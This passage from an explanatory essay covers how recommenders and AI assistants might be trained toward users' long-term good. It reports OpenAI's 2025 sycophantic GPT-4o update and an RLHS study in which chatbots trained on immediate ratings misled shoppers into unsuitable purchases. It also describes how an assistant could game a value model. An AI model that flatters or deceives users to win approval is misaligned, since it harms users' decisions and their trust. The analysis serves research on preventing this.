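The fading effect suggests that messages have a cost that the next half hour does not reveal. Suppose a reminder gets the learner to practise for 6 extra minutes tonight but irritates her, so that she practises 1 minute less on each of the next ten evenings. An algorithm that counts only tonight would send it, although it costs her 4 minutes overall. A later version of HeartSteps kept a running tally of recent messages and set the expected loss of future responsiveness against the immediate benefit of sending another. Oralytics, an app that encourages toothbrushing, builds a similar charge into its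 reward:

reward = brushing quality − cost of the message

The cost applies when the person has recently had many messages, and it takes effect sooner for someone who already brushes well.

The designers have to estimate the size of this penalty for sending messages. If they set it too low, the app sends too many, and if they set it too high, the app doesn't send messages that would help. They also assume that the proximal outcome leads to the distal one. That is a safe assumption for brushing and dental health, but much less safe for minutes of practice with an assistant, which may be doing the exercises for the user.

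### Keeping some users on the old version

A company needs to check any of these forecasts against what eventually happens, which it can do with a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the old version for months. A closely related long experiment at Google, by Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang, became a model for the industry in 2015. They showed random groups of users different numbers of ads for weeks, then showed everyone the same ads and compared how often each group clicked. Any difference at that point had to come from what users had learned. People who had seen more ads had learned to ignore them, so a short test overstated the revenue from adding more. Google later halved the number of ads in its mobile search results.

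Sigerson and colleagues report that typical experiments now last between three days and three months, and that at least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for longer. Effects on retention are especially slow. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If it approaches that size exponentially, a one-week test captures only about 16% of the eventual effect and a three-month test about 88%. Effects can also shrink over time, as when Pinterest added notification badges to its app and the gain in daily users fell from 7% to 2.5% over a test lasting more than a year.

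During a long holdout, engineers have to maintain the old version, and the people on it go without improvements. Companies also tend to stop experiments early when the results are very good or very bad, so the experiments that run for a long time are not typical. And if the new version keeps changing, the holdout measures the combined effect of every update since it began. A company that compared its feed with a three-year-old version could find that the current feed had harmed its users' Portuguese, but not which of a hundred changes was responsible.

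Forecasts and holdouts are therefore most useful together. The company could judge each update by a six-week unaided test, keep a group of learners on the old ranking for three years, and then compare their Portuguese with the forecasts. According to Sigerson and colleagues, even a few long experiments can show whether an index predicts well, but mainly for changes similar to those tested. An index that was accurate for changes to the order of videos could still be badly wrong about a feature that gives learners the answers.

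## Changing what a recommender optimizes

A measure of a long-term good changes what people see only if the company builds it into the ranking. The simplest place for it is the score, the weighted sum of predictions that gave the comedy sketch 0.72 and the lesson 0.14 in the first invented example. Suppose the company adds another prediction, the probability that the learner would say the next day that the video had been worth her time:

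new score = old score + w × P(worth her time)

If a model puts that probability at 0.60 for the lesson and 0.35 for the sketch, the order depends on the weight w.

| Weight w | Lesson | Sketch | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.72 | Sketch |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.07 | Sketch |
| 3 | 1.94 | 1.77 | Lesson |

The lesson moves ahead once w exceeds 2.32, the gap between the old scores (0.58) divided by the gap between the new predictions (0.25). If the model instead predicted 0.50 and 0.45, w would have to exceed 11.6. At that weight, an error of 0.05 in either prediction could reverse the order again, so the company needs an accurate model as well as a willingness to raise the weight.

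Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, describe two other ways companies adopt a new target. They can train the underlying models on it, or favour updates that improve it when deciding what to launch. A launch decision doesn't require a prediction for each video, so it suits slow outcomes such as results on a yearly language test.

### Rewarding other kinds of engagement

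The smallest change is to reward a different kind of engagement. Platforms that ranked by clicks promoted misleading headlines, so many switched to ranking by the time people spent after clicking. YouTube did this in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%, according to a 2021 post by Cristos Goodrow, one of its vice presidents. Stray and Vendrov's group warn that moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. The learner would see fewer misleading titles, but the new target doesn't favour a lesson over a sketch that holds her attention longer.

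In 2018, Facebook began to favour posts likely to start "meaningful social interactions". It gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021. People comment on insults as well as on news of a friend's new job, and Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts more sensational to gain reach.

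Stray and colleagues describe the new target as an explicit proxy for well-being and note that no information on outcomes had been published by 2021. Few ranking changes have come as close to targeting friendship. But a comment takes seconds to write, and counting comments does not show whether two people are still close a year later.

### Asking whether the time was well spent

Surveys go further because they let people say that they didn't value something they clicked on. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time. According to Goodrow, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Like Meta with Reels, YouTube trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would respond. It checks the predictions against answers it kept out of the training data.

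*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) calls this method promising and says it is common in industry but has attracted almost no public research. The review, whose contributors included staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, stresses that predicted answers are still a proxy and that companies must keep checking them against real ones.

Surveys probably influence feeds less than these examples suggest. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, draws on conversations with platform designers and product managers. It explains that companies often use surveys to gauge general sentiment without putting the answers into the ranking, because they worry that the answers are noisy and that surveys annoy users. Pinterest is a partial exception because it asks users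 about qualities such as "inspiration" and uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch.

What the company asks the learner matters, because she could honestly give comedy full marks every night. Asking whether the video helped her Portuguese would at least address the right goal. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives some reason to think she could answer accurately, since the programmers who learned less with an assistant also reported learning less. But a learner can overrate a pleasant lesson, so the company would still need to compare her answers with test results.

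### Following stated preferences

A platform can ask the learner what she wants and rank accordingly, instead of predicting what she will approve of. It could add a term to the score for videos that serve a goal she has typed in, but identifying those videos is difficult. Stray and colleagues observe that a post about football may help someone organize a party with friends or merely report last night's score, and a topic label does not distinguish the two. The label "Portuguese" would likewise cover both a drill on the subjunctive and a comedian's jokes about it. The researchers suggest channels built around goals, such as learning the guitar, which would need models of what a video does for a person as well as what it is about.

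In the research covered by the 2022 review, only a few percent of users ever use most recommender controls. Satisfaction is also a poor test of whether controls work. In one experiment, people were happier with a feed that had controls even though the controls had random effects. In another, people could adjust the diversity of their feed, but the diversity they perceived did not correlate with the diversity they got.

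Of the options so far, only users' stated goals could direct a feed toward something as distant as speaking Portuguese in three years. They would do little for the many users who never state a goal, and they don't show whether a user is making progress.

### Separating impulse from considered value

A platform could try to infer people's considered preferences from behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues use a model to explain why longer sessions are ambiguous, and researchers have looked for clearer signals. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Arpit Agarwal and colleagues assume that a gratifying item brings people back soon and then loses its influence, while a useful one keeps bringing them back for much longer. If so, an algorithm can use the timing of return visits to estimate the two effects separately and rank items by usefulness alone. The method worked on synthetic data.

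A more direct approach is to ask people when they are less likely to act on impulse. Stray and Vendrov's group suggest showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and viewing, then asking them to reflect before rating how well it matched their goals. A learner who discovered that she had watched nine hours of comedy and forty minutes of Portuguese lessons might ask for a different balance. But she would be judging how she had spent her time, and the summary could not show how much Portuguese she would have learned if she had spent the month differently. Inferring value from return visits has the same limitation, since she may benefit most from a lesson three years later in Recife, without it ever affecting when she opens the app.

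### Suggesting breaks

Most major platforms offer reminders to take a break, which users have to set up themselves. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, designed an algorithm that decides when to suggest one. They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Viewing uses up a person's interest as foxes use up rabbits, and a break gives interest time to recover. Solving their equations for the long-run average gives

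requests = (γ/δ) × [1/(1 − p) − (α/β)/(1 − p)²]

p is the share of requests that the app answers with a break suggestion instead of a video. α is how fast the habit of using the app fades, β is how strongly the content reinforces that habit, γ is how fast interest recovers, and δ is how fast viewing uses it up. The number of videos watched is the number of requests times (1 − p). The table uses invented values, with γ/δ at 10 and α/β at 0.2.

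| Share of requests answered with a break | Requests | Videos watched |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 30% | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| 60% | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| 70% | 11.1 | 3.3 |

The algorithm is designed to maximize long-run engagement, measured by how often people make requests. In this example it would choose 60%. The learner would watch fewer videos, which might free some time for practice, but she would reach for her phone more often. The equations don't include Portuguese, and a break gives her a chance to do something else without making her more likely to practise. Saig and Rosenfeld found that their method beat short-sighted alternatives, but they tested it on simulated users built from two real datasets, so it is unknown how people would respond.

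### Asking what happened outside the app

Some companies ask users about events that their logs cannot record. The dating app Hinge has a feature called "We Met" that asks users about the quality of their dates. A date is much closer to what people want from the app than a swipe or a message, and users answer soon enough for Hinge to connect the answer with a particular match.

Couchsurfing matched travellers with people willing to host them. According to Joe Edelman, who worked on its metrics, the company estimated how many hours a guest and host spent together and asked whether the time had been good. It then subtracted the time they had spent on the website, whereas most platforms try to increase that time. If two people enjoyed 20 hours together after 3 hours of searching and writing messages, Couchsurfing counted 17 good hours.

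These measures come closer to capturing relationships than any others discussed here, but two people can enjoy a weekend together without becoming friends. A site could ask again a year later whether they are still in touch.

A feed for language learners could ask whether they had held a conversation in Portuguese that month, or invite them to take an unaided test. Because it is hard to tell which videos contributed to the result (the credit assignment problem), the result would be more useful for choosing between versions of the ranking, each tried on a large random group, than for scoring individual videos. Of these options, only outcomes outside the feed can measure mastery itself, rather than approval or continued use of the feed.

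### From an open problem to two months

Stray and colleagues concluded in 2022 that long-term well-being was a major open problem for recommenders, and that optimizing for outcomes over "months to years" was one of the difficulties. Most algorithms ranked items by the user's immediate response. Product teams managed slower outcomes by monitoring richer data and adjusting the system, usually to improve purchases, subscriptions or retention. These adjustments serve the average user. An algorithm could in principle learn what serves each person, but it would need accurate individual measures that are easy to collect. It would also have to optimize over long periods, because users can take three to six months to adapt fully to a change.

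Designers have made progress at the short end of that range. Spotify now ranks some podcasts by predicted listening over the next 60 days. The 2022 review also expressed hope that reinforcement learning could plan sequences of material for students. The 2026 programming course used it to choose each student's practice problems, which raised exam scores. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experiment by researchers working with Meta in which Facebook's ranking responds over several months to feedback from users who opted in, rather than to a single survey answer. The article gives no results.

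None of these systems optimizes for a good that takes years. Spotify still optimizes for use of its product, and the programming course had a syllabus and a final exam, which a general feed lacks. The remaining problem is mostly measurement, because an algorithm cannot plan towards users' fluency if nobody tests it.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

The most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into rules is the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by a group of researchers, technologists and policy experts. It argues that platforms have options besides today's feeds and purely chronological ones, and recommends that they optimize for "long-term user value". The institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines this by people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences and aspirations. The best evidence is the preferences users state through controls and settings.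 Where those are missing, a platform can use the accounts people follow, survey answers, or predictions based on what other users have said. Engagement alone does not count as evidence. Whether the platform has got users' preferences right can be checked with outside surveys of regret.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) puts this into legal language for American states. A platform would have to:

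- set its personalized feeds, by default, to maximize one or more measures of long-term user value;
- publish each input to its ranking, and group the weights into four bands by importance;
- disclose the targets by which it judges the teams that design the ranking;
- keep a holdout group for at least 12 months, publish the results and pay for an independent audit every year.

Users could sue for $5,000 per violation, or for their actual losses if those were greater.

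This would reach further than any voluntary change so far. The definition covers the learner's wish to speak Portuguese, and a platform could adopt a language test as one of its measures. But the bill requires only one measure and lets each platform choose it. Predicted survey answers qualify, so a company might comply by maximizing the predicted share of viewers who call a video worth their time, and the comedy would keep its place in the ranking. The holdout would not expose the problem, because the company would report the same measure for both groups. Publishing the measures and the staff targets might do more, since outsiders could see that nobody was testing for outcomes that take longer to appear.

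### What legislators have adopted

Bills based on the model have made little headway. A senator in Illinois filed the full version in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to a committee that month and that in March the Senate set the committee a deadline of 27 March. Minnesota's version went to both chambers in March, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI’s Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines*. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026) lists no Senate action that spring beyond the bill's introduction and an added sponsor. An Alabama bill borrowed the rules on transparency and user control but left out the default and the holdouts, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026).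 LegiScan's *AL HB171* (2026) lists that bill as dead. No state appears to have enacted the long-term value default.

The proposals may have had more influence in Europe. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the European Commission incorporated some of the concepts into its guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms.

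American states have preferred to restrict personalization for children. Szalinski (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs law regulating how social media platforms interact with children* that Illinois passed such a law unanimously. From 2028, platforms may not use a minor's viewing history to choose what appears in the feed. The feed may contain only material the child has requested or searched for, posts from creators the child follows, and private messages. A fifteen-year-old learning Portuguese could still follow a teacher, but the platform could not use the lessons she had already watched to pick the next one.

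Courts are still deciding how much states can regulate personalized feeds. In August 2026 a judge declined to block California's law on such feeds for minors, reasoning that a personalized feed mirrors users' own interests and is not the platform's speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Google, Meta and TikTok are challenging a newer California ban on personalized feeds for under-16s. In *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*, Calvert (2026) says the courts should strike down that ban. The judge's reasoning might not protect a law that specifies what a platform's feed should optimize for. In *Introducing Model Legislation for Better Algorithmic Feeds*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute concedes that its bill might not survive a constitutional challenge.

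Lawsuits have done more to limit how long teenagers can use a feed than to change what the feed optimizes. Meta's 2026 settlement with 51 attorneys general, worth up to $17.1 billion, imposes daily time limits on users under 18. In *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute objects that the settlement leaves ranking almost unchanged. On ranking, Meta must only remind teenagers four times a year that they can choose a chronological feed, and fewer than 2% of users have adopted some of Meta's optional safety tools.

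### Whether long-term value pays

Companies have a reasonable commercial case for optimizing engagement. Advertisers pay for attention, and many platforms judge their staff by engagement figures, so a team that lowers them this quarter may be judged poorly even if users benefit next year. Jonathan Stray, the lead researcher on both reviews, told Tech Policy Press that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention and is not always bad for users. His reason is much the same as OpenAI's for tracking return visits.

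Better social outcomes can also cost a platform money. *Getting people to share more with their friends isn’t always worthwhile* describes a Facebook experiment, presented as evidence in an American antitrust case against Meta, that led people to post more of their own material. People spent less time on the app and opened it fewer times a day. A government lawyer pointed out that people who leave after seeing all their friends' posts will see fewer advertisements.

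But a loss in the first weeks does not always last, as Facebook found when it sent fewer notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes a post by the company's data scientists, who had suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the app more. They therefore ran the experiment for a year, which was long enough to see the gain.

Instagram avoided even the initial loss by changing what its model predicted. A model that predicts clicks sends notifications to people who are likely to tap on them, many of whom would have opened the app anyway. The new model estimates how much a notification raises the chance that someone opens the app. If that chance is 90% without a notification and 91% with one, sending it adds only one percentage point. Meta (2022) reports that the new model sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

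Changes to the ranking itself have sometimes succeeded too, as YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos eventually did. In a two-month experiment on the social network Bluesky, a feed that limited the influence of a few extreme users reduced people's exposure to toxic material. Northwestern University (2026) reports that after the election these people enjoyed Bluesky more than users of an engagement-based feed did, though Bluesky's users lean left. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports similar success with rankings that reduced political hostility, in a trial that could alter feeds only on desktop computers.

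Each of these changes removed something that annoyed or dissatisfied people, and they could notice the improvement within months. The learner may never notice that a different feed would have taught her more, so a company that helps her become fluent cannot count on the same reward. The Knight-Georgetown Institute sees more promise in businesses that charge users for a recognizable result, such as a relationship on Hinge or a better job through LinkedIn. A language service could charge for fluency in the same way. It would lose subscribers as they became fluent, but they might recommend it to friends, who could hear for themselves whether it had worked. A general video feed funded by advertising cannot win customers this way, and it loses the chance to show the learner advertisements on evenings she spends talking to Brazilians.

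## Changing what an assistant is trained on

A developer who wants an assistant's replies to serve a long-term good has to change what training rewards, because an assistant has no list of videos to reorder. The best-documented change of this kind went wrong. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

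### How the sycophantic update got through

During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

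Harmless changes can combine, as an invented example shows. The reward in this example is the primary score plus w times the predicted approval. A candid reply has a primary score of 0.7 and predicted approval of 0.6, while a flattering one has 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval (w) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 1.22 |

Two teams could each add 0.4 to the weight, test their change alone and find that the candid reply still wins, but it would lose to the flattering reply once the company combined the changes.

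Before release, the update's results looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. No test required for release measured sycophancy, even though the company was already researching emotional reliance. OpenAI relied on the user data and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

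The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, which are much the same momentary signals that the update had given more weight. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will do well on a test that counts them. OpenAI needed a measure that flattery would not improve, such as a test for unjustified agreement or a follow-up question to users a week later.

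OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results are good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It did not define long-term satisfaction or say over what period it would measure it. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would help with flattery that people tire of, as they tired of the friendliest AI in the four-week British trial. It would do less for the language learner, who could be satisfied with her assistant for years without learning much Portuguese.

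### Judging a reply after its consequences

A rater who compares two replies has to guess what each will lead to, and the replies can influence the guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before judging.

They define a person's utility as the discounted sum of rewards that follow the conversation. Let s be the state of the world and z the person's state of mind when the conversation ends. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect if the world is in state s and the person acts on z. There are then two ways to value a conversation:

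foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over the states s that the person believes possible

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over the states s that a separate simulator considers possible

An assistant's words change z. The foresight value depends on z through both what the person does and how well they expect it to turn out, so the assistant can raise this value by creating false hopes. The hindsight value depends on z only through what the person does, because the simulator computes the consequences without using the assistant's claims.

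Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but no set on sale has it. Buying a suitable set is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. An honest assistant says that none is suitable, and the shopper leaves with 0. A dishonest one makes the shopper 95% confident that a certain set has 8K. The foresight value of that conversation is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, so a rater who shares the shopper's beliefs scores the lie above the honest answer. If the simulator uses the set's true resolution, the hindsight value of the lie is −1, and the honest answer scores higher.

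The simulator can also make mistakes, but the assistant can't cause those mistakes through persuasion, so training no longer rewards the assistant for making people too optimistic.

### What happened in the simulated shop

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that help people choose products, restaurants or online courses. Each case offered three options with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the features, but the customer had to ask about them. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two chatbots had given better service. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons as training data for each kind of advice.

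Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a product with the feature scored the lowest price among the products that had it, divided by the price paid. In one case, two televisions had the required 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one would score 1, and buying the more expensive one would score 0.77.

In the main hindsight condition, the judge received information only about the item the customer bought. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction rescaled to between −1 and 1. PPO trains the assistant with a separate preference model, as in standard RLHF, while DPO trains it directly on the comparisons.

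| Training method | When the judge gave feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Straight after the chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Straight after the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced nearly perfect satisfaction, but customers would have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight feedback made utility positive, even when the simulator was no larger than the assistant. For restaurants and courses, training Llama-3-8B on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and reduced utility, while hindsight training substantially improved utility.

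Training in the shop also had some effect on other tests. On tests for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight feedback. Results on a sycophancy test, which measured how much the model's answers shifted with the user's stated preferences, moved in the same direction, but only slightly.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item. The researchers counted a return as regret.

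| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings in the top row are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer either chatbot. Immediate ratings were correlated with utility among people who used the hindsight version, but there was no detectable correlation among people who used the other chatbot. An honest assistant may therefore make immediate ratings more informative, because people know what they are rating.

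### From buying a television to learning a language

These are strong results for a simple kind of decision. The shoppers chose among three items with imaginary money, in a study that took about five minutes, and the simulator only had to look up the outcome in a table. Liang and colleagues also compared their simulated customer with 30 people, and its choice between two shops matched the majority's in all ten cases. That supports the simulation of shopping, but it doesn't show that a model can predict how a person's life will go.

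For the language learner, the simulator would have to predict how good her Portuguese will be next spring if the assistant polishes her clumsy sentence tonight, and how good it will be if the assistant instead points to the verb and asks her to retry. If the simulator wrongly predicts that people learn as much from reading a correction as from making one, training will favour polishing. The assistant would then be optimizing a flawed proxy, even though it had not deceived anyone. A developer could test a simulator by having it predict the results of trials that were not in its training data, such as the experiments in which people doing fractions lost access to GPT-5.

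The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far a simulation that stops after N steps can misjudge the difference between two assistants:

largest error = γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

The most a forecast can miss by stopping after N steps shrinks as N grows, but slowly if the discount factor γ is close to 1. With one step a day and γ at 0.999, stopping after 30 days could miss up to 97% of the largest possible difference. Stopping after three years could miss up to 33%, and after ten years about 3%. Simulating years is faster than waiting for them, but each added year makes the forecast less reliable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query may not capture a long, multi-stage process.

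Training with hindsight can still fail when the judge doesn't know about the alternatives. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $770 and one at $950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one, and the customer bought it. The judge saw that the customer was satisfied and the dishwasher had the right racks, but didn't know there was a cheaper one. Similarly, the learner never sees the years she would have had with a stricter assistant. Liang and colleagues also tried giving the judge full information about every option. The equivalent for the learner would be to simulate both histories and show them side by side.

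### Signals for advice that unfolds over weeks

Anderson and colleagues address conversations that have no single purchase to check. Their example is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Suppose a man asks an assistant every week why a woman takes days to answer his messages. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may well be true. Repeated reassurance can delay an honest look at whether she is interested, but a rater who sees one exchange at a time has no reason to mark any reply down.

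The easiest remedy that Anderson and colleagues propose is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being. This includes helping the user live with uncertainty instead of settling the matter too early, inviting him to consider the other person's perspective, and offering sympathy without endorsing his interpretation. The assistant might say that waiting is hard and that slow replies could mean several things, then ask what he has noticed when he and the other person meet.

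A model can score millions of replies this way without waiting for outcomes, but someone must first show that the markers predict results that matter. Like any surrogate outcome, the markers can improve while the real outcome does not. For example, an assistant could learn to add a line about the other person's perspective to every message while the man keeps checking his phone.

A more expensive option is to train a second model, called a value model, to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out for the user. The developer would follow up with some users, perhaps three months later, and ask how clearly they now see the situation they had discussed. The value model would learn from their answers which conversations tend to lead to good outcomes, and the assistant's training could use those predictions while new conversations were still going on.

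Comparing whole histories directly requires the most resources. A developer would collect pairs of long conversations and what users said afterwards. Training would then favour conversations that ended in less regret or more clarity over those that ended with "I wish I'd seen it sooner". Nobody has to work out which reply made the difference, because the label applies to the whole history.

Collecting enough labels may be less of an obstacle than waiting for them. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons, which would take 20,000 labelled histories. If one user in ten answered a follow-up, a company would have to ask 200,000 people, or 0.04% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had when OpenAI withdrew its update. A harder problem is that when two men get different advice, the advice may not explain why their outcomes differ. They also had different women in mind, and one may have seen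 things clearly only because the woman told him. Randomly assigning users to different versions of the assistant would even out such differences on average.

### Rewarding progress before the outcome arrives

A value model's predictions are useful because they arrive sooner than the outcome, but a careless developer could change the goal by rewarding them. Anderson and colleagues point to potential-based shaping, a technique that Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It adds a bonus after each step:

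F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before a reply, s′ is the situation after it, and Φ, the potential, is a number assigned to each situation. If Φ is the predicted outcome, the assistant gets a bonus when its reply improves the prediction and a penalty when its reply makes it worse.

Suppose the outcome is the man's clarity after three months, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the prediction starts at 0.5. Two reassuring replies would lower the prediction to 0.4 and then 0.3, while two replies that help him think about the evidence would raise it to 0.6 and then 0.8. In each case, the final prediction turns out to be right. The numbers are invented, γ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, and Φ drops to zero once the outcome is known.

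| | Bonus after reply 1 | Bonus after reply 2 | Bonus when the outcome arrives | All bonuses | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures him | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Helps him think | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The bonuses add up to −0.5 in both rows because each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the starting prediction, which is subtracted. With γ below 1, the same terms cancel after discounting. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from every possible conversation, so the best way of replying stays the best. But shaping provides feedback earlier. Without it, the training algorithm can't use the follow-up result until it arrives, and then has to estimate which reply deserved the credit. With shaping, the reassuring reply receives a penalty of 0.1 immediately.

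The same arithmetic shows why shaping cannot supply a missing goal. If the developer deletes the outcome column, both rows total −0.5, so the assistant has nothing to learn. If the developer fills the column with return visits instead, Φ becomes a prediction of return visits, and the assistant learns sooner how to bring the man back. Someone still has to specify the long-term objective "upstream", as Anderson and colleagues put it.

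The guarantee also applies only to the full sum. If a developer rewards the assistant for a high prediction, or omits the last subtraction, the prediction itself becomes the goal. The assistant may then learn to produce conversations that the value model scores too highly.

Anderson and colleagues want developers to use these signals alongside separate targets for helpfulness, support, truthfulness, honest uncertainty and the user's agency. They would also set explicit limits on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation. In the invented example of OpenAI's update, the flattering reply scores highest if approval has a large enough weight. Such a limit could exclude replies above a certain level of flattery, which would rule that reply out at any weight. This requires a reliable measure of flattery, which OpenAI's release process lacked in April 2025.

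### Longer memories and shorter tests

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to other stages of development. It argues that developers should train AI to support human flourishing as well as to avoid harm, and several of its technical proposals concern long-term goods. Its contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the paper sets out a research programme, not the companies' plans.

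Laukkonen and colleagues want a new kind of training data, drawn from interactions that last a very long time. A model trained on it could learn to return to an important decision months later, or to resist a momentary request that conflicts with a goal the user has stated. The researchers also want reward models that can represent a conflict between values, such as honesty and comfort, and resolve it according to the user's situation.

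One proposal is for an assistant's memory to give a person's long-term projects priority over impulsive requests. A language learner's assistant might store her wish to speak Portuguese in three years, recall it when she asks for a finished email, and offer to correct her draft instead. This is probably the easiest of the proposals to try, because it doesn't require retraining the model. But the assistant has to remember the right things. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general effect.

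Because long studies are slow, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest quick markers of later flourishing. Some come from self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, and measure whether people feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others. Another is "scaffolded success", where the assistant helps someone complete a task and also builds their skill to do it alone next time. An assistant would score well if the learner sent her email tonight and needed fewer corrections next week.

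Scaffolded success looks more promising than the other markers because a developer can check it against unaided performance. The evidence for relying on people's reported feelings is mixed. Programmers who worked without an assistant correctly reported learning more, but in the trial that asked people to give up AI, differences in felt competence and autonomy appeared too late for an immediate survey to measure. *Positive Alignment* reports no experiment that trains a model on any of these markers, so their value as rewards is still unknown.

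### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Both companies publish documents that describe how their assistants should behave, and both reject engagement as a goal in itself. Anthropic's, which it uses in training, is more explicit about long-term interests. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to give appropriate weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to immediate interests. They want people to return to Claude as to a good friend, because it does them good and not out of compulsion.

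Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, so Claude should treat a request for a Portuguese email differently once it knows the user is trying to learn the language. This fits the results of the skill experiments fairly well, since finished answers did the most harm to people who needed the practice.

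OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help the user. OpenAI's own goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently. It wants them to follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, with defaults that include avoiding sycophancy.

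Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment about what is good for a particular user, while OpenAI relies more on rules and on what the user asks for. If a learner relies too much on Claude to write her emails, Claude might notice and tell her, though it could be wrong about her. A model that follows instructions closely is more predictable, but it may keep writing her emails for years if she never asks it to stop.

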